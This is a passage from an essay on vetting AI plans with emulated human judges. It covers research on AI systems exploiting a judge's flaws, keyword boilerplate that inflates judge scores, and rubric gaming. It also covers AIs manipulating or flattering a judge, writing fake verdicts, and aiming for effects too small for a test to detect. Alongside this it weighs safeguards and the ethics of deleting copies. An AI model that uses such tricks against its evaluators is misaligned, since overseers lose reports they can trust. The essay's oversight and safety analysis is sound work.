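where N is the number of answers per step, p is the chance that the AI produces the meaningless answer, and a is the chance that the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, an answer that the AI gives 1% of the time and the judge accepts 75% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.01 × 0.75 = 1.92. No flaw with a lower exposure than this took hold in their main experiments.

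In all 12 main training runs where exploitation occurred, the first flaw to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The flaw the judge accepted most readily came first in only six. Each exploited answer had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took over. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw with a rule, they correctly predicted which would come next in three of four runs. Patching the engineer's known weaknesses one at a time might likewise just lead the AI to exploit the next one.

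Overall accuracy was a poor guide to which judge was safer. Of two related judges, the more accurate one was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in only one. However, Lyu and colleagues had deliberately taught their AI to produce the meaningless answers occasionally. Without this, the AI exploited nothing within 300 training steps. Exploitation also happened only on hard problems, where a trick was often the only way to earn a reward.

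Giving the judge a different problem each time offers little protection. When the DeepMind team trained on a fifth of the data, the solver's ability to get the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. The team attributes this to the judge making similar mistakes on many questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. An AI could therefore use a hundred routine maintenance plans to learn how to win the engineer's approval for the one that matters.

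Even a rare success becomes likely over enough attempts. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of fooling a fresh copy of the engineer. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the AI forgot each attempt as completely as she does, it would fool her about three times in 300 attempts. Suppose instead that it remembers the first trick that works and reuses it from then on, and that the trick works on every fresh copy. The chance that attempt k succeeds is then the chance that the AI has found the trick by attempt k, or 1 − 0.99ᵏ. Adding this up over 300 attempts gives an average of about 206 successes.

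The calculation probably understates the danger from an AI that learns from its failures, because its attempts aren't independent and its chance of success will rise above 1% as it goes along. But the calculation probably also overstates the danger in another way, since a trick that works may work on only some plans or some copies.

### Limiting what the AI can learn about the judge

The most direct safeguard is to keep the verdicts from the AI. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic system that rewrote another AI's instructions to raise the scores a judge gave that AI's answers. The system found that the judge favoured certain keywords and made every answer begin with meaningless boilerplate full of them, and the scores rose. The system could not have learned which words to use without the scores.

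AI developers use judges mainly to train models, and training requires verdicts. If the overseers withhold the engineer's verdicts from the AI to keep her approval a trustworthy check, they may have to give up using that approval to improve the AI. Some verdicts also can't be kept secret. For example, if the AI knows whether the utility installed its software, it knows what the engineer decided.

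The overseers can accidentally leak the judge's preferences. If they ask for 20 drafts of the plan and keep the one she likes best, they are doing what Arcadia Alignment did, and they are searching for her weak points even if the AI never learns the result. The same happens if a developer trains five versions of the AI and releases the one whose plans she approves most often.

A second safeguard is to limit the AI's attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of fooling the engineer, five attempts give the AI about a 5% chance of fooling her at least once, compared with 95% for 300. Since tricks carry over between questions, the limit has to cover everything the AI ever submits to her. A strict limit would also reject some good plans, since a good plan might need six revisions to satisfy her and would be thrown out after the fifth. And because the limit counts only attempts on her, an AI that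 practised on a language model trained to imitate her might arrive with a trick that works the first time.

The overseers could also keep a judge out of training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, with one judge scoring its answers against a checklist. A panel of three leading models from different companies scored the same answers, but its scores were not used in training.

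With a weak training judge, the reward rose sharply while scores from a three-member panel levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in medicine, the share of checklist items newly credited by the judge but rejected by all three panel members rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

For the grid plan, the held-back judge would be a second engineer, because another copy of the first would share her weaknesses. If the first engineer approves more and more of the AI's plans while the second approves fewer, the AI is probably learning to please the first. A steady gap between them means little, because the second engineer may just be stricter. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes this point about language-model judges, noting that a constant bias can't cause one judge's scores to rise while the other's fall.

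A held-back judge has drawbacks besides the time it takes to run her. If the overseers change the AI whenever the second engineer objects, they gradually select for plans that please her as well, and eventually they will need a third engineer. The two engineers could also make the same kinds of mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues found this with their weak and strong judges, whose mistakes were of the same kinds in nearly the same proportions, although the weak judge made about seven times as many.

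Asking both judges the same narrow question can also hide a problem. In the same experiments, strong judges that used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers, but strong judges without it preferred the untrained model's. The trained model had learned to cover everything on the list, while its answers became less accurate and less relevant. If the first engineer fills in a form about time limits and page numbers, the overseers should simply ask the second what she thinks of the plan.

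They should also test both engineers on many cases. The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* agreed with people 80% of the time on the 15 software projects its developers had used to adjust it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

### What carries over to emulated people

The basic problem doesn't seem to depend on the judge being a language model. It requires a judge whose flaws stay the same and an AI that can try many things and keep what works. The DeepMind team suspects that strong enough training will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless something else in the process prevents it. An engineer whom the overseers reset to the same morning is such a source. Nobody has tested the hypothesis on people, because a person can't be kept in a fixed state.

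An emulated grid engineer will have different weaknesses from a language model. She won't mistake a meaningless string for a safety analysis, and she probably won't believe a paragraph that claims to be her own verdict, but she might be swayed by flattery, tiredness or a colleague's good name. A figure such as DeepMind's 150-word limit is evidence about one small Gemini model, so the overseers would have to find the right limit for her by experiment.

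There is also direct evidence that people and language models change their minds differently. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* found that asking models how confident they were made them easier to persuade, whereas psychologists have found the opposite in people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after each message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinion, and the rest moved a lot early on and then drifted partway back. Language models playing the part of these people didn't reproduce the pattern. On a 100-point scale of how human the changes looked, the models scored about 65 and real people scored 80. Another language model assigned these scores, which is a weakness because it may also misjudge how people change their minds. Still, the result is a reason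 not to use a language model in place of the engineer to estimate how easily an AI could sway her.

People are also slower. Each training run by Lyu and colleagues used 76,800 answers. If the engineer spent two hours on each, she would need about 17.5 years of uninterrupted simulated time, so training against a single copy of her would be impractical. A thousand copies running at ordinary human speed would finish in less than a week.

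The engineer has some defences that the DeepMind judge lacked. Before saving her emulation, the overseers can warn her that AIs sometimes write fake verdicts into their arguments, and she might then recognise a variation nobody had described to her. Developers can also put warnings in a language model's instructions. The DeepMind team suggests trying this but hasn't shown that it works. A warning may not be enough for people either, since an AI can persuade them even when they notice it trying to.

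The engineer can also refuse to decide, whereas DeepMind's judge had to call every answer right or wrong. She can say that forty pages aren't enough and ask someone to test the backup controller. This helps only if the overseers treat "I can't tell" as a reason to wait, instead of sending the question to fresh copies until one approves. Early DeepMind experiments that let a debate end in a draw got no better results than having no critic. An AI trained on the engineer's verdicts would also learn which arguments make her stop asking for tests.

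## Consent, deletion and the number of copies that may be run

A judge who can refuse to decide may also have a right to refuse to take part. To test the AI's pages on the grid engineer, the overseers run copies of her, give some of them text they suspect will flatter, frighten or exhaust them, and end every copy after its verdict. An ethics committee would not let them treat a living engineer this way.

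Whether running and deleting copies of an emulated engineer wrongs her depends partly on whether she has experiences. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious, and that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. Others think that only biological brains can be conscious. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, suggest that it would be unreasonable to put the chance that an emulation has interests comparable to a human's below 1%. Even at 1%, a test that deletes 320 copies would end an expected 3.2 beings with such interests, although the actual number would be either 320 or none.

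### Forgetting, killing or sacrifice

Suppose a copy of the engineer starts at two o'clock, reads until four and gives her verdict. The overseers then end that copy and start another from the two o'clock state.

On one view, an emulated judge whose copy is deleted after an afternoon's work has only forgotten that afternoon. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) imagined that some emulations would see the end of a copy as death, while others would mind it little more than forgetting a party because they were too drunk. Hanson expected evolution to favour the relaxed ones, since they would accept risky work that others declined. Their attitude could spread this way even if it is mistaken.

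Shulman connects the relaxed attitude with the views of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is the memories, intentions and traits that link a person at one time to a person at another. The new copy has all of the engineer's memories, intentions and traits except those from the last two hours.

But unlike someone who forgets a party, the four o'clock engineer doesn't wake up the next day. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed or leaned towards believing that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that the traveller dies. As Shulman acknowledges, the survey asked only about a successor who continues from where the traveller left off. The new copy of the engineer is more like a sibling, sharing her past only up to two o'clock.

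On another view, the overseers have killed her. One commenter on Armstrong's proposal said the hourly resets amounted to mass murder. Another called the idea hideous and would consider it only because everyone else's lives were at stake. Bradley and Saad accept that a person might survive having some memories erased, but they argue that deleting a copy leaves nothing of that person. They add that death could be worse for an emulation than for a human, because the emulation might otherwise have lived indefinitely.

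The emulated person might also accept a copy's deletion as a sacrifice. Shulman suggests that a soldier prepared to die for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. On this view each copy dies, so the cause must be worth dying for. Preventing a national blackout might be, but checking a routine maintenance plan isn't.

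These views imply conflicting policies for the overseers. If a reset is like forgetting, they should keep each run short so that each copy loses little, but if it is killing, they should end as few copies as possible. Splitting a two-hour review among twelve copies who read for ten minutes each would make each copy's loss trivial on the forgetting view, but on the killing view it would kill twelve people instead of one.

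### What Bradley and Saad object to

Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe, the company stages situations that tempt her to act against humanity, often letting her believe she has escaped. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It also keeps returning her to her most productive states, such as believing she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday.

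They list ten wrongs that the company plausibly commits and conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning minds like Emma, though they don't claim that it could never be justified. The engineer's overseers treat her more gently than the company treats Emma, since they don't rewrite her values and her tests take hours rather than millions of subjective years. But at least three of the ten wrongs are relevant to her.

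The first is destruction. The company might plead self-defence, but Bradley and Saad answer that many of the copies it deleted threatened nobody, and that the company itself created any danger Emma posed. The overseers have a similar problem. A copy might be dangerous if the AI's pages persuaded her, but the overseers gave her those pages to read.

Testing can also make Emma suffer. The AI may use guilt or fear to manipulate her, and the overseers may want to test her judgment when she is exhausted or grieving. Bradley and Saad accept that causing suffering is sometimes justified, as in medicine, but Emma's suffering is mostly avoidable and not for her benefit.

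The overseers may also deceive the engineer. A practice case works best if she thinks it is real, and they may not tell her which group she is in. Bradley and Saad think that deceiving someone on a large scale for other people's benefit is wrong, even if lying sometimes isn't.

They consider two defences. One is that the company could, as compensation, give Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall. They reply that a generous gift to a stranger doesn't make up for a theft from you. If that is right, giving one copy of the engineer a long and happy life doesn't compensate the copies that the overseers ended.

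The other defence is that harming Emma prevents something worse. Bradley and Saad point out that people have excused many atrocities by appealing to a greater good, so the standard for accepting this defence should be extremely high. That is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't rule the defence out. A long national blackout would kill people, and a test that prevented one might meet the standard. The overseers shouldn't be the only ones to decide whether it does. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that due process and the balancing of rights can reconcile AI rights with safety, and an independent review before each test would be a modest version of this.

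*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that if AI systems have states resembling welfare, those states will affect how they behave, so safety researchers should care about them whatever the systems' moral status. The argument seems even clearer for an emulated person. A frightened or resentful engineer may judge a plan differently from a calm one, so treating her well also makes the test more informative. This reasoning doesn't settle whether the overseers may delete her afterwards.

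### Agreeing on behalf of a later copy

Bradley and Saad doubt that consent could justify Emma's treatment, because the company would have to shape her mind before she could agree to anything. This objection doesn't apply to the engineer, who can read the test plan, talk to her family and refuse before anyone scans her brain. She can also agree to some deception without knowing the details, as patients in a drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo.

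However, the living engineer goes home after the scan, while each copy remembers signing the form and has to accept that she isn't the one who went home. Living research volunteers can normally withdraw at any time, because people change their minds. Bradley and Saad likewise warn that consent at one point doesn't guarantee consent later. Most copies may still agree after an hour's reading, but any copy who objects is about to lose her own life.

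The overseers could ask each copy for consent again as soon as she starts. Because the copies would be nearly identical then, nearly all of them would probably give the same answer. But if the overseers end any copy who refuses, refusing gains her nothing, so asking is worthwhile only if she has some alternative.

One of Armstrong's commenters would have volunteered for the resets but wanted shorter trial runs first. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved states of a mind could approve or veto later changes after seeing the effects of those changes, which could make such trials useful. A fresh copy of the engineer could read how exposed copies said they felt, without seeing the AI's pages, and decide whether the tests should continue.

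Consent would be easier to get from a judge who doesn't mind resets. Another commenter proposed somebody enlightened in the Buddhist sense, who wouldn't be anxious about the self. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent isn't always enough, since market demand could turn copies of one unusually compliant person into an enormous exploited underclass. A compliant person may also be bad at resisting a persuasive AI. The overseers could instead alter the emulation so that she welcomed being ended, but they would be testing someone other than the engineer they chose.

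The living engineer needs protection too, since a leaked record of her copies' weaknesses would also expose hers.

### Alternatives to deletion

The overseers could store exposed copies instead of deleting them. For the most advanced AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman recommend saving the full state whenever an instance ends, and suggest that spending about 0.1% of the running budget on this might be reasonable. If saving everything costs too much, they suggest keeping enough information to rebuild the final state exactly.

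If the emulation is deterministic, the overseers could store only the original saved state, the forty pages and the random numbers used in each run. But to recover the engineer as she was at four o'clock, they would have to put her through the same two hours again, including the manipulation, unless they had also stored her final state.

Storing the copies means she could be woken later, but it doesn't oblige anyone to wake her. Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys the backups. The copies could also be stolen, and a test that stores 320 of them gives thieves 320 more files to take. Hanson worried that if pirates stole a single copy of someone, millions of illicit copies of that person might end up working as slaves.

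*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) advises researchers who study AI systems with possible moral status to minimise deletion and to report what they do with each branch of an experiment. Overseers could easily follow the reporting advice by publishing how many copies they ran, stored and ended.

Letting the copies live on apart from the judging would answer the charge of killing most directly, but it is expensive. A test with 320 copies would create 320 people who all remember the same home, job and family. If each lived another 40 years, somebody would have to pay for 12,800 years of life to answer one question about the grid. Half of these people would also have read the AI's pages, so the overseers would have to either release people whom the AI may have won over or confine people who have done nothing wrong. Bradley and Saad's list of wrongs includes such confinement.

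At the least, a copy should be able to stop the test, and stopping should lead to storage or continued life rather than deletion. This makes the results harder to interpret, because copies that stop give no verdict. Suppose 40 of the 160 exposed copies stop, and 54 of the other 120 approve the plan. The approval rate among those who finished is 45%, but if all 160 had finished, it could have been from 34% to 59%. The overseers could decide in advance to count stopping as not approving, which is the safer choice for a power grid.

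The AI could also exploit the right to stop. Its pages might tell the engineer that the overseers plan to end her at four o'clock and that the AI is on her side. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* cautions that a strong refusal to be deleted doesn't prove that an AI system has a self or welfare. This caution applies less to an emulated person, who would have ordinary human reasons to object. The overseers can find out whether the pages contributed by comparing how often copies stop with and without reading them, but an objection that the AI encouraged may still be sincere. If the overseers could overrule every objection because the AI might have caused it, the copies would have no real right to stop.

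### The cost of one question

If the overseers shorten each run to one hour, a test with two groups of 160 copies uses 320 subjective hours of the engineer's life, or eight forty-hour weeks, to answer one question. Twenty separate questions would require 6,400 copies and more than three working years of subjective time.

Few people would object if 320 living engineers each volunteered to read for an hour, though this would take as much human time as the test. In the test, however, the overseers end 320 copies, so people who see this as killing will want a limit on the number of copies, even if each run is very short.

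A limit on the number of copies makes small effects harder to find. The table assumes that 30% of unexposed copies approve the plan, and uses the same 5% significance level and 80% chance of detection as before. The figures for the smallest tests are rough.

| Copies allowed, both groups together | Subjective hours | Smallest rise the test can reliably find |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 53 points |
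| 50 | 50 | 37 points |
| 100 | 100 | 27 points |
| 320 | 320 | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 8 points |
| 2,748 | 2,748 | 5 points |

With a limit of 100 copies, the overseers would miss a 15-point rise about two-thirds of the time. They would probably learn little from testing those 100 copies, which may be worse than running 320 copies or none. An AI that knew the limit could also aim for an effect too small for the test to detect.

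*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes putting AI models under threats and pressure, but recommends using both "no more, and for no longer, than the result requires". Bostrom and Shulman point to the "three Rs" of animal research: replacement, reduction and refinement. The overseers could replace some tests by checking the AI's claims against the equipment, and refine others by letting the engineer rest.

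Reusing the unexposed group would reduce the number of copies. If the AI submits five versions of its case for the same plan, testing each separately takes 1,600 copies, while comparing all five with one unexposed group takes 960. But an unusual result in the shared group would distort all five comparisons.

The overseers could also test in stages, with the stopping rule fixed beforehand. If the first 22 copies already show a very large effect, they needn't start the other 298. They couldn't stop this early if the effect were small. It takes about 4,900 copies to detect a rise from 48% to 52%, which could reverse a majority vote, and the overseers would have to decide whether detecting it is worth ending that many.
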